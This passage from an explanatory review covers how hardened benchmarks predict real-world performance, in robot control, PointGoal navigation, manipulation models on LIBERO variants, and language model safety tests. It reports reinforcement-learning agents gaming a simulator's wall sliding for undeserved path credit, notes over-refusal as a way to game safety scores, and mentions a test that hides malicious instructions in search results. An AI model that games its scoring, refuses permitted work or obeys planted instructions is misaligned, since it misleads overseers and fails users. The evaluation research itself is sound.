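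The best method also depended on the type of disturbance. RAP did best with white noise on the actions, and PPO did best with large amounts of white noise on the observations. When the disturbance was a step on the actions, SAC was slightly ahead for small steps but failed early as they grew, while PPO stayed almost perfect up to 5 newtons. The two robust methods, RARL and RAP, did no better overall than the ordinary ones. In further tests on a simulated drone, they beat PPO, but each only on the type of disturbance it had trained against. This resembles the results for image classifiers, where robustness to one kind of damage was a poor predictor of robustness to another.

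Controllers that perform similarly without disturbances can perform very differently when the physics changes. Glossop and colleagues trained another version of PPO on cart-poles whose physical properties, such as pole length, varied widely from run to run. On the standard cart-pole, its average error was 0.28, slightly worse than plain PPO's 0.18. When they multiplied the physical parameters by 1.5, its error was 0.18 and plain PPO's was 17.3. Multiplying them by 8 was easier for plain PPO, whose error was then 6.9. On the drone, this kind of training had no clear advantage.

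All of this took place in simulation, so it can't show which controller would drop a real pole. There is more evidence for navigation, because one benchmark was saturated, hardened and saturated again within about three years, and researchers ran some of the agents tested on it on real robots.

### PointGoal navigation with perfect sensing

In PointGoal navigation (PointNav), a simulated robot starts in a building it has never seen and has to reach a point given as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west. It has a camera that also measures depth, but no map. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. It succeeds only if it stops close enough to the target.

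Success alone ignores wandering, so the benchmark also uses success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

For run i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that succeeds after driving 10 metres when the shortest path was 8 metres scores 0.8 for that run.

Agents trained on 2.5 billion frames of simulated experience reached the target 99.6% of the time, by nearly the shortest route. The simulation made this easier by executing every movement exactly as commanded and by giving the agents their exact position and heading at every step, through a sensor called GPS+Compass. No such sensor exists for unmapped indoor spaces. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, point out that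 an agent that knows its exact position can trivially tell when it has arrived.

### The 2020 version

For the next competition, AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the organisers rewrote the task with the stated aim of predicting how an agent would do on a real robot. They removed the position sensor and added noise to the camera's colour and depth readings. They also made movements inexact, using errors that other researchers had measured on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, and changed what happens when the robot hits a wall.

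*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents that had succeeded 99.6% of the time succeeded 0.3% of the time under the harder conditions. The winning entry, described in *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman, 2020), guessed the layout of areas the robot couldn't yet see and reached the target in 27.5% of runs. The other five entries ranged from 0.2% to 25.3%, so the test separated systems again, although three of the six were below 10%. The order depended on the measure. The organisers ranked entries by SPL, which put a system with 19.2% success in second place, ahead of one with 25.3%.

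The noise directly caused little of this drop in performance, although people often attribute the drop to adding realistic noise. Later experiments let us separate the effect of the noise from that of the missing sensor. The table gives success weighted by path length (SPL).

| | No noise | Sensor and movement noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position given | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| No position sensor | 0.15 | 0.00 |

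The top row comes from *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022), and the bottom row from Zhao and colleagues. The tests used different sets of homes and somewhat different rules, so only large differences are informative. Given its exact position, an agent trained for the noisy version reached the target 99.8% of the time. Its lower SPL was mostly unavoidable, because even a planner with a full map scored only 0.84 when its movements were inexact. Without the position sensor, the standard agent almost never reached the target, even with no added noise.

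Noise matters indirectly, because it makes a robot's position harder to work out. If movements were exact, a robot could in principle track its position by adding up its own commands, a method called dead reckoning. Datta and colleagues tried this without noise and got an SPL of only 0.30. When the robot bumped into something, it moved less than commanded and could not detect or correct the error afterwards. With inexact movements, every command adds a further error.

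### The recovery, and what it measured

The remedy was visual odometry. After every action, a neural network compares two successive camera images to estimate how far the robot moved and turned between them, and the robot updates its estimate of where the target is. The errors accumulate, and the 2020 rules left little room for them. A robot that drives 8 metres in a straight line with its heading wrong by 2.6 degrees ends up 36 centimetres to one side, which is the whole margin allowed.

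Datta and colleagues came second in 2020 with an early version. They trained the odometry network separately, then added it to a navigation agent, so that only the odometry network would need retraining for a new floor or robot. Zhao and colleagues kept this design and made the odometry more robust, for instance by training a separate network for each type of action. By March 2021 their system had reached 71.7%, compared with 64.5% for the previous best. Partsey and colleagues then scored 94% on the 2021 test and 96% on the validation homes, mainly by using a larger network and ten times as much odometry data.

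Partsey and colleagues kept the same navigation network throughout their experiments, so success in the validation homes rose from 64% to 96% purely because the odometry improved. A difference in score on the hardened benchmark may therefore not reflect any difference in how well two agents choose a route or avoid furniture. This isn't necessarily a fault, since real robots do need to know where they are, but it makes the ranking depend on how well each odometry network suits the test's images. When they moved their agent to a different collection of scanned buildings, success fell from 96% to 79%, compared with a fall from 99.8% to 94% when the agent was given its exact position.

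The organisers considered the noisy version solved and dropped it. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* that even an agent that always knew its exact position could reach an SPL of only 0.76 under the noisy rules, and the best entry had 0.74. Partsey and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their results do not effectively "solve" the task. By 2023, AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023) included only tasks in which the robot looks for a type of object or for the object shown in a photograph.

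On a real LoCoBot, without any adaptation, the agent succeeded in one of nine trials. Nine trials is a small sample, but an agent with a true success rate of 50% would do this badly only about 2% of the time. The 94% success rate in the simulator was a poor forecast of the success rate in that setting.

On average, though, the robot covered 92% of the distance to the target and avoided obstacles well. Its main difficulty was stopping close enough. A small error in its estimate of its own position would explain this, although Partsey and colleagues didn't measure the cause. If that was the cause, the hardened test identified the right weakness but badly underestimated how often it would lead to failure. Only one agent took part in the trial, so we can't tell whether the test ranked agents correctly.

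### Nine agents in a real room and its copy

The 2020 rules grew out of an experiment that did compare several agents. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent that beats another in Habitat, the competition's simulator, also beats it on a robot. They placed cardboard boxes as obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, using easy, medium and hard layouts. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the simulator, so that every real run had a matching simulated run with the same start and target.

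The experiment tested nine agents. Three used depth readings, three used colour images, and three used depth that another network had estimated from colour images. Within each group, the agents differed in how they had been trained. Each agent made each of five trips three times in each of the three arrangements, for a total of 405 runs on a LoCoBot and 405 in the simulator. The real runs took about 40 hours.

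The robot's own wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 centimetres, which was too inaccurate for a task where success means stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. Kadian and colleagues therefore mounted a laser scanner on it, which the later competition would forbid, and this reduced the error to about 7 centimetres.

They first used the simulator roughly as the 2019 competition had. The Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real success scores was 0.18. Eight of the nine agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so the simulated test was saturated on this measure, but their success on the robot varied widely.

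SPL still varied between agents in the simulator, and its correlation with real SPL was higher, at 0.60. But 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in opposite orders in the simulator and the room, giving a Kendall's τ of about 0.5.

### The sliding exploit

Part of the trouble was that Habitat and several other simulators borrowed wall sliding from video games. When a player walks into a wall at an angle, most games let the character slide along it, because stopping dead is annoying. In the simulators, a robot that was touching a wall and tried to move forward would also slide along it and end up further on.

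Agents trained with reinforcement learning exploit anything that raises the reward. These agents learned to push against a corner and let the simulator slide them past it instead of steering around it. The scoring encouraged this further, because Habitat measured each movement as a straight line from its start to its end. After a slide, that line could cut through the wall, and the agent got credit for a path shorter than any real robot could take. A real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches something, so the same command doesn't move it past the corner.

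Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and retested the same agents without retraining. Average SPL in the scanned room fell from 0.67 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 in the real one. The test became harder because agents could no longer benefit from sliding, which is impossible in the real room.

They say that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own results are milder. The three agents trained with sliding on came third, fourth and sixth of the nine in the real room, with an SPL of about 0.6. These agents had scored higher in simulation, in two cases by about 0.2.

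### Choosing the settings that predict best

Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings whose scores best matched the real ones. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of movement noise, from none to the full amount measured on the LoCoBot. The best of the 22 combinations had sliding off and no noise.

| | Sliding on, no noise | Sliding off, no noise |
|---|---|---|
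| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

One change meant to make the simulator more realistic greatly improved its predictions, but the other, adding noise, made them worse. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the noise model didn't match conditions in the room, even though it came from measurements on the same type of robot. Noise also makes the simulated scores vary by chance, which would weaken their correlation with real-world scores if each agent made only a few dozen runs.

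The improvement from 0.18 to 0.844 is probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best setting using the same nine agents that they used to report the result. A correlation over nine agents is also uncertain. A fairer check would choose the setting with some agents and test it on others. Still, they had a clear physical reason for removing sliding that didn't depend on the search.

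A bigger limitation is that the 0.844 correlation was measured in a simulated copy of one room. Deleting 5% of the triangles that make up the scan reduced the correlation by 23%. The competition itself took place in Gibson, a collection of scans of other furnished buildings. Kadian and colleagues also report each agent's SPL there, but they don't correlate it with SPL in the real room. That correlation is about 0.74 with sliding on and about 0.24 with sliding off, so turning off the exploit made the benchmark a worse predictor of performance in the real room, even though it made the copy a better one.

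Much of this comes from the agents that had trained with sliding. In the Gibson buildings, their SPL fell to about 0.35 when sliding was off, which put them among the worst. A cluttered home has many more obstacles to get stuck on, such as table legs, than an open floor with a few boxes. The harder benchmark may therefore have predicted performance in real homes but not in this room. Nobody ran the nine agents in real homes to check.

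AI Habitat cites this experiment as the inspiration for the 2020 rules, but it supports only one of the three main changes, the removal of sliding, at least for an open room. The competition also added movement noise from the same source as the noise that the search had set to zero. The third change, removing the position sensor, lowered scores the most. Kadian and colleagues had never tested it, since their robot always had its approximate position.

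Noise that makes a test worse can still improve training. For all three kinds of sensor, agents trained with the full amount of movement noise did better in the real room than agents trained with half of it. The best of the nine agents had also trained with the full amount.

### Three methods in six real homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) found a case where the simulator's images caused the problem, rather than its physics as in the room experiment. The robot had to find a given type of object, such as a bed or a potted plant, in an unfamiliar home. The researchers compared three methods on a Stretch, a slim mobile robot, in six real homes, with 60 runs per method.

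- The classical method builds a map as it goes, marks any objects it recognises, and heads for the nearest unexplored area.
- The modular method builds the same map, but a trained network looks at it and chooses where to search, having learned for example where couches tend to be.
- The end-to-end method feeds the camera's images into one large network, which directly outputs the next movement.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
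|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The three methods scored about the same in simulation, but one of them failed in more than three quarters of the real runs.

However, the 77% and the 23% come from different versions of the end-to-end method. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each ten times in one real home, then tested the best one in all six homes. Each row below adds a change to the version above it.

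| Version | Success in simulation | Successes in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| Best simulator version | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| Uses the robot's own camera settings | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| Recognises objects with a model trained on real photographs | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Skips the final stage of reinforcement learning in the simulator | 48% | 3 of 10 |

The version that scored 48% in simulation succeeded 23% of the time in the six homes, and the version that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded in a real home. The simulator was badly wrong about this method in both cases. Gervet and colleagues also say that success in simulation was often inversely related to success in reality. The table suggests this, but the evidence is thin, because if the two versions were equally good, all three real-world successes would still go to the one that scored lower in simulation about 10% of the time.

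The simulated benchmark couldn't reveal the end-to-end network's trouble with real images. The simulator builds its homes from 3D scans, and images of those scans have smears, holes and odd textures that real rooms don't have. The network was trained and tested on such images, so its dependence on these flaws couldn't lower its score. Gervet and colleagues measured the problem separately with a model that outlines and names the objects in a picture. When they trained it on simulated images, its precision was 0.45 on other simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end robot has to cope with that loss at every step of a long search.

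The classical and modular methods avoid most of this. They recognise objects with a model trained on real photographs, then make a floor plan of 5-centimetre squares marked as wall, bed, couch and so on. A floor plan of a scanned home looks much like one of a real home, so the part that decides where to go receives familiar input. To confirm that the homes themselves weren't the cause, Gervet and colleagues scanned one of them and ran the same searches in the copy. All three methods scored about the same there as on the simulated benchmark.

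Even for the modular method, which the simulator rated fairly well, the reasons for failure hardly overlapped. It failed six times in the real homes, five times because the depth sensor misread reflections in mirrors and televisions or produced noise that made an open door look closed on the map. None of the failures came from misrecognised objects. In the simulator, where depth readings were perfect, more than half of the failures came from misrecognised objects, because the scans had made them hard to identify, and most of the rest came from flaws in the scanned floors. An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition and missed the depth errors that caused most of the real failures.

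The end-to-end method did worse in the real world when Gervet and colleagues trained it with Habitat's indoor depth noise added to the simulator. This suggests that the noise didn't resemble the errors of their robot's camera. They recommend building a noise model for each type of robot, based on the sensor it will carry.

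## Perturbing robot manipulation tasks

A robot that handles objects usually receives instructions in words, so an evaluator can change the wording as well as the sensors and the scene. The leading systems are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", outputs a short series of arm movements, then repeats the process with new images. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations in which a person steered the arm.

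Researchers usually test robot manipulation models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks in four suites. The robot fetches a bowl from different places in the first suite, puts different groceries in a basket in the second, pursues different goals in a kitchen in the third, and completes tasks with several steps in the fourth. A full evaluation runs each task 50 times. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

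LIBERO is saturated. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores between 96.52% and 98.10% for six models, so neighbours in the ranking are about 0.3 points apart on average. Over 2,000 runs, chance alone moves the gap between two such models by about 0.5 points. A high score also proves little about a model's abilities. Jiang and colleagues trained a model that can't process language and gave it the number of each task instead of the instruction. It has 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known VLA, but it still succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of runs on the three shorter suites and 92.4% on the long one.

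### Ten thousand variants of forty tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, turned the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants by changing one of seven things at a time:

- **Camera:** the main camera moves further away, circles the scene, or turns by a few degrees.
- **Robot:** the arm starts in a different pose.
- **Language:** a language model rewrites the instruction.
- **Light:** the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
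- **Background:** the walls or the tabletop get a new texture.
- **Noise:** blur, fog or a frosted-glass effect damages the images, much as in ImageNet-C.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Language | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
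| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

Much of OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance for camera changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so the wrist camera still provides a familiar close-up. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera would help if someone bumped the outside camera, but the score doesn't measure what happens when the wrist camera itself is smudged or loose. Having several cameras isn't enough by itself, since π0 also takes several images.

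Fei and colleagues built the benchmark from 14,000 candidate variants by removing those that all or most of their models solved, then balancing the rest. This filtering was mild. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 59.7% to 56.4% under camera changes and rose from 85.8% to 88.7% under lighting changes.

Fei and colleagues then sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by counting how many of four models succeeded: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that encodes movements differently) and UniVLA. All four solve a level 1 variant, and none solves a level 5 variant. The four models' average success therefore has to fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% as the level rises, so plots of this decline reveal little about them. The levels are more informative for a new model, but they still depend on which variants these four failed, so a level 5 variant could be very demanding or impossible.

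LIBERO-Plus separates some models that score almost the same on LIBERO. UniVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera score within about a point of each other on the original tasks, but 42.9%, 53.6% and 55.8% on LIBERO-Plus. Across all ten models, the original scores and the LIBERO-Plus totals have a Spearman correlation of about 0.82. π0-FAST changes rank the most, rising from eighth to fourth.

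### Why rewording seemed harmless

Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points, although some of the new instructions were bizarre. "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to propel a flat surface used for holding food towards an area for adjusting cooking heat. Either the model was very good at interpreting language or it made little use of the instructions.

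Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the grocery tasks, and its success rate fell sharply only on the long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate dropped almost to zero because the robot usually still fetched the original object. The model had apparently learned to infer the task from the scene.

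In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in other tests. When they replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path and picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm grasped at the place where it normally stood. They write in the introduction that even slight paraphrasing badly hurts the models' performance, but in the results they describe the models as stable under rewording and attribute this to overfitting. The account in the results fits the other experiments much better.

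A good score under rewording can therefore be a bad sign. Someone with a robot in the kitchen will ask for the soup one day and the sauce the next, with both on the counter. Such a change in goal is probably much more common in a home than an odd rewording of a familiar request, but LIBERO-Plus's language variants don't include it because every rewording keeps the original goal.

LIBERO-PRO does include new tasks in familiar scenes, and they change which model comes out ahead. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model to control an arm by trial and error, without demonstrations. The model succeeds in only 74.4% of runs on LIBERO, far below π0.5, the successor to π0. But on the new tasks it succeeds in 57.4% of runs, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. Across four of LIBERO-PRO's perturbations, it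 leads π0.5 by 62.1% to 53.3%. It also succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, but Tang and colleagues didn't run π0.5 on that robot, so we can't tell from the trials which ranking was right.

### When the objects move

Moving objects also greatly reduced success rates in LIBERO-PRO. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and for π0.5 at about 0.4. The arm typically reached for the old location. In the kitchen-goal suite with objects moved, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

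π0 scores 70.4% under LIBERO-Plus's layout changes, which also involve moving objects in the same simulator. The difference is largely a matter of design. LIBERO-Plus combines moved targets with variants that only add clutter, which most of the models in Fei and colleagues' comparison handled well, and the distance that an object moves is up to the designer. Neither 70% nor 0% can forecast how often π0 would fail in a kitchen without some measure of how far things move there. The zeros are also a floor effect, since they can't show whether OpenVLA or π0 is better.

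Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect rote memorisation. Jiang and colleagues tested a narrow version of this claim by drawing new starting positions with LIBERO's own generator. Three models' success rates changed by less than a percentage point, so the models hadn't just fitted the starting positions in the test. Jiang and colleagues also point out that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test conditions outside the training data, so a lower score may reflect weak generalisation instead of overfitting. The distinction matters less for predicting failures than for deciding how to train a better model, because the robot misses a bowl that has moved in either case.

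### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of the ABot-M0 model on ordinary LIBERO data and ran it once on every variant. The model succeeded on 96.75% of the original runs and 80.0% of the variants. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) lists ABot-M0 at 81.6% and its own model at 73.0%, and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 72.7%.

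These models had no extra training on perturbed tasks. Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 perturbed demonstrations, which raised its total from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score under changes to the arm's starting pose, which the new demonstrations didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Two models with totals near 80% can therefore have very different weaknesses, so comparing them requires knowing what each one was trained on.

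The total also depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark has. Camera and starting-pose changes make up 31% of LIBERO-Plus, and background changes 11%. The table compares Ma and colleagues' run of ABot-M0 with *PLaW-VLA*.

| Change | ABot-M0 | PLaW-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 65.7% | 41.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.8% | 73.5% |
| Language | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Light | 94.9% | 93.1% |
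| Background | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Noise | 90.2% | 55.2% |
| Layout | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| All variants | 80.0% | 72.7% |

ABot-M0 leads by about seven points overall, but PLaW-VLA could do better in a factory with a fixed camera, controlled lighting and unchanging instructions, where only the arm's starting pose and the layout vary. If those two changes are equally common and as severe as in the benchmark, PLaW-VLA would fail 18% of the time and ABot-M0 30%.

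### When a harsher setting is easier

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) is another hardened version of LIBERO, with more kinds of disturbance. It applies 22 perturbations at three levels of severity, including delayed commands, faulty joint readings and changes to the weight and friction of objects. Seven models scored between 79% and 97% on clean runs and between 40% and 63% on perturbed ones. The models ranked in a similar order on both (Spearman correlation of about 0.88), but the perturbed runs separated some that had tied on clean ones. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA, for example, both scored 95% on clean runs but differed by 7.7 points on perturbed ones.

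Chen and colleagues define severity by the size of the change, but bigger changes didn't always do more harm. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one stray object on the table, 82% with three, and 93% with five. Chen and colleagues warn that each figure comes from only 200 runs, so small reversals may be chance, but the gap between 75.5% and 93% is about five standard errors, which is too big to be chance. GR00T N1.7 and another model, TBD-VLA, also improved by about 10 points each as objects were added. Chen and colleagues offer several general explanations for such reversals, such as lucky side effects on the arm's path, but don't establish which one applies here.

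The results at the mildest severity suggest a problem with the benchmark itself. π0.5's success rate was 97% on clean runs, but between 60.5% and 76% with every one of the 22 perturbations. With JPEG compression at quality 90, which people can barely see, it was 22.5 points lower than on clean runs. It would be odd for so many different and mostly slight changes to do such similar damage. Something else may have differed between the clean and perturbed runs, in which case LIBERO-MOR exaggerates how fragile the models are. The ranking could still be sound if the extra difficulty affected all seven models about equally.

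LIBERO-MOR also complicates the finding that models ignore their instructions. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's to 1.5%, while the other five models did about as well as under other mild changes. OpenVLA-OFT therefore can't be ignoring the text completely. The object named in the text seems to have little effect on its movements, but some unfamiliar sentences still disrupt them.

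### Five models on real robots

Real robots fail much more often than LIBERO scores suggest. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three models on LIBERO and on 11 real tasks, such as placing shoes on a rack, from the public testing platform RoboChallenge.

| Model | LIBERO | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 12.7% |
| StarVLA-α | 97.8% | 33.6% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The LIBERO scores also don't predict that StarVLA-α would succeed nine times as often as π0 on the real tasks. Those tasks were different from LIBERO's and probably harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of moving to the real world from the effect of changing the tasks.

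A better test would match the tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) does this for nine tabletop tasks, using five models: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers ran them in three simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, and on a real arm. They applied four kinds of change:

- Vision changes alter blur, contrast and lighting.
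- Layout changes move objects.
- Language changes reword the instruction.
- What they call behaviour changes replace the object to be handled with an unfamiliar one.

The study includes 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. For each kind of change, the researchers ranked the five models by success in each simulator and on the real arm. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the simulated and real rankings.

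| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Language | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models in their real-world order when instructions were reworded, but its ranking under visual changes was unrelated to the real one. A simulator that predicts well for one kind of change can therefore be useless for another, although with only five models a high correlation can easily be luck. REALM, which has the most realistic images, predicted real-world results best on average.

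REALM's average correlation with the real rankings depends heavily on one strong model, π0.5, which came first in all four of REALM's rankings and first or second in all four real ones. Without π0.5, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.45 over the remaining four models. REALM also ranked the models in the same order for vision changes, language changes and unfamiliar objects, whereas the real order was different each time. It seems to have measured how good the models are in general more than how well they cope with a particular change.

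SIMPLER may have been at a disadvantage because its designers built it to reproduce two specific real robot setups. The researchers had to add some perturbations that the simulators lacked, and they changed REALM's layout test to move the target object as well as the clutter around it. The correlations therefore describe these adapted versions, not the benchmarks as released.

### How costly a wrong order is

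Spearman's correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring models alike, even though swapping two nearly equal models does little harm. SIMPLER's designers introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, that takes the real gap into account. It works in three steps:

1. For each pair of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order, take the difference between their real success rates. Pairs in the right order count as zero.
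2. For each model, keep only the largest of these differences.
3. Average the results over all the models.

Suppose three models succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time on a real robot. If a simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, each has a worst violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the MMRV is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.07. If it swaps the last two instead, the MMRV is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

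REALM's average MMRV was 0.030, compared with 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.128 for SIMPLER. REALM's ranking errors thus mostly involved models whose real success rates were a few points apart. The worst single result was SIMPLER's 0.226 for language changes.

However, the real trials were too few to rank such models reliably. The researchers ran each model five times per task under each change, so each real success rate comes from about 45 runs. A gap of three percentage points is less than two runs out of 45. If two models each succeed about half the time, their measured rates need to differ by about 20 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Some of REALM's apparent ranking mistakes, and some of its correct rankings, may therefore be due to chance in the real trials.

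### Which changes do the most damage

The study also compares failure profiles. For each model, it places the success rate under each change on a scale from 0, for the least harmful change, to 1, for the most harmful:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

A model that succeeds 70% of the time under vision changes, 60% under language changes, 50% under layout changes and 30% with unfamiliar objects gets scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The table shows the average scores across the five models.

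| | Vision | Language | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the most harmful change for every model, since an average of 1.00 is possible only if all five models score 1. REALM ranked the changes in the same order as the real robot tests. In VLA-Arena, layout changes were the most harmful for every model, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on layouts before unfamiliar objects, the biggest real weakness. SIMPLER's numbers aren't directly comparable, because its scale leaves out unfamiliar objects.

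The scale doesn't show how much a model's success rate falls. A model that drops from 52% to 50% gets the same 0 and 1 as one that drops from 90% to 10%, so an engineer would also want the raw success rates.

The researchers argue that simulators with realistic failure profiles also rank models more accurately. REALM did best on both counts, followed by VLA-Arena and then SIMPLER. The idea is sensible, but three simulators are very little evidence for it.

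They also found that the simulator's predictions improved after they trained the models on a few REALM demonstrations of each task, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the failure profiles matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the models had learned the simulated tasks so well that some of the changes no longer affected them. The improvement may be smaller for models that weren't used to choose the number of demonstrations, as with the simulator settings that Kadian and colleagues chose.

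### What this implies for LIBERO-Plus

This study did not include LIBERO-Plus, and a search found no other work that ran the same models on both LIBERO-Plus and real robots. Jiang and colleagues consider a full test of this kind impractical because researchers haven't agreed on a set of real tasks and retraining every model on the same demonstrations costs too much. Chen and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

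Two of the models, π0 and π0-FAST, were tested on both LIBERO-Plus and the real arm. π0-FAST beats π0 on LIBERO-Plus, 61.6% to 53.6%, but π0 ranked higher on the real arm under all four kinds of change. π0 also ranks higher on the original LIBERO, so for this one pair, only the saturated benchmark matched the real trials.

The reason seems to be the mix of changes tested. π0-FAST scores far higher than π0 when the outside camera moves (65.1% against 13.8%) and when the arm starts in a different pose (21.6% against 6.0%), but the real trials tested neither change. If we leave those two categories out of LIBERO-Plus and pool the rest, π0 leads by about 74% to 70%. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and robots, so this one comparison can't settle how well LIBERO-Plus predicts real-world results. But a buyer choosing between these two models would need to know whether the camera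 is likely to move.

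## Making safety tests for language models harder

In most safety tests for language models, the model fails if it does something it was asked to do but shouldn't have done, whereas a robot arm fails its test if it doesn't do what someone asked.

In the ordinary version, an evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests, one at a time. A second language model, the grader, reads each answer and decides whether it breaks the developer's rules. The score is the share of answers that don't. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so developers also send harmless requests on touchy subjects and count the refusals. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the example of asking for a Spanish translation of "How do I build a bomb?" (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's safety tests.)

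### Scores at the ceiling

Good models score close to the maximum because the harmful requests are blunt. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and a model that recognises one needs no further skill to refuse it. GPT-4o and o1 were already close to perfect on the standard set in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

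Both companies now describe these tests as saturated. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a score of 99.64% and wrote that the tests had lost much of their use for finding changes in behaviour, though they could still show when a new model was clearly worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its older standard tests as "relatively saturated".

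Replacement tests can saturate quickly too. One of OpenAI's tests hides malicious instructions in the search results and other material that a model reads while working. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed scores on this test rising from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped the test as saturated two months later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Rewriting the requests

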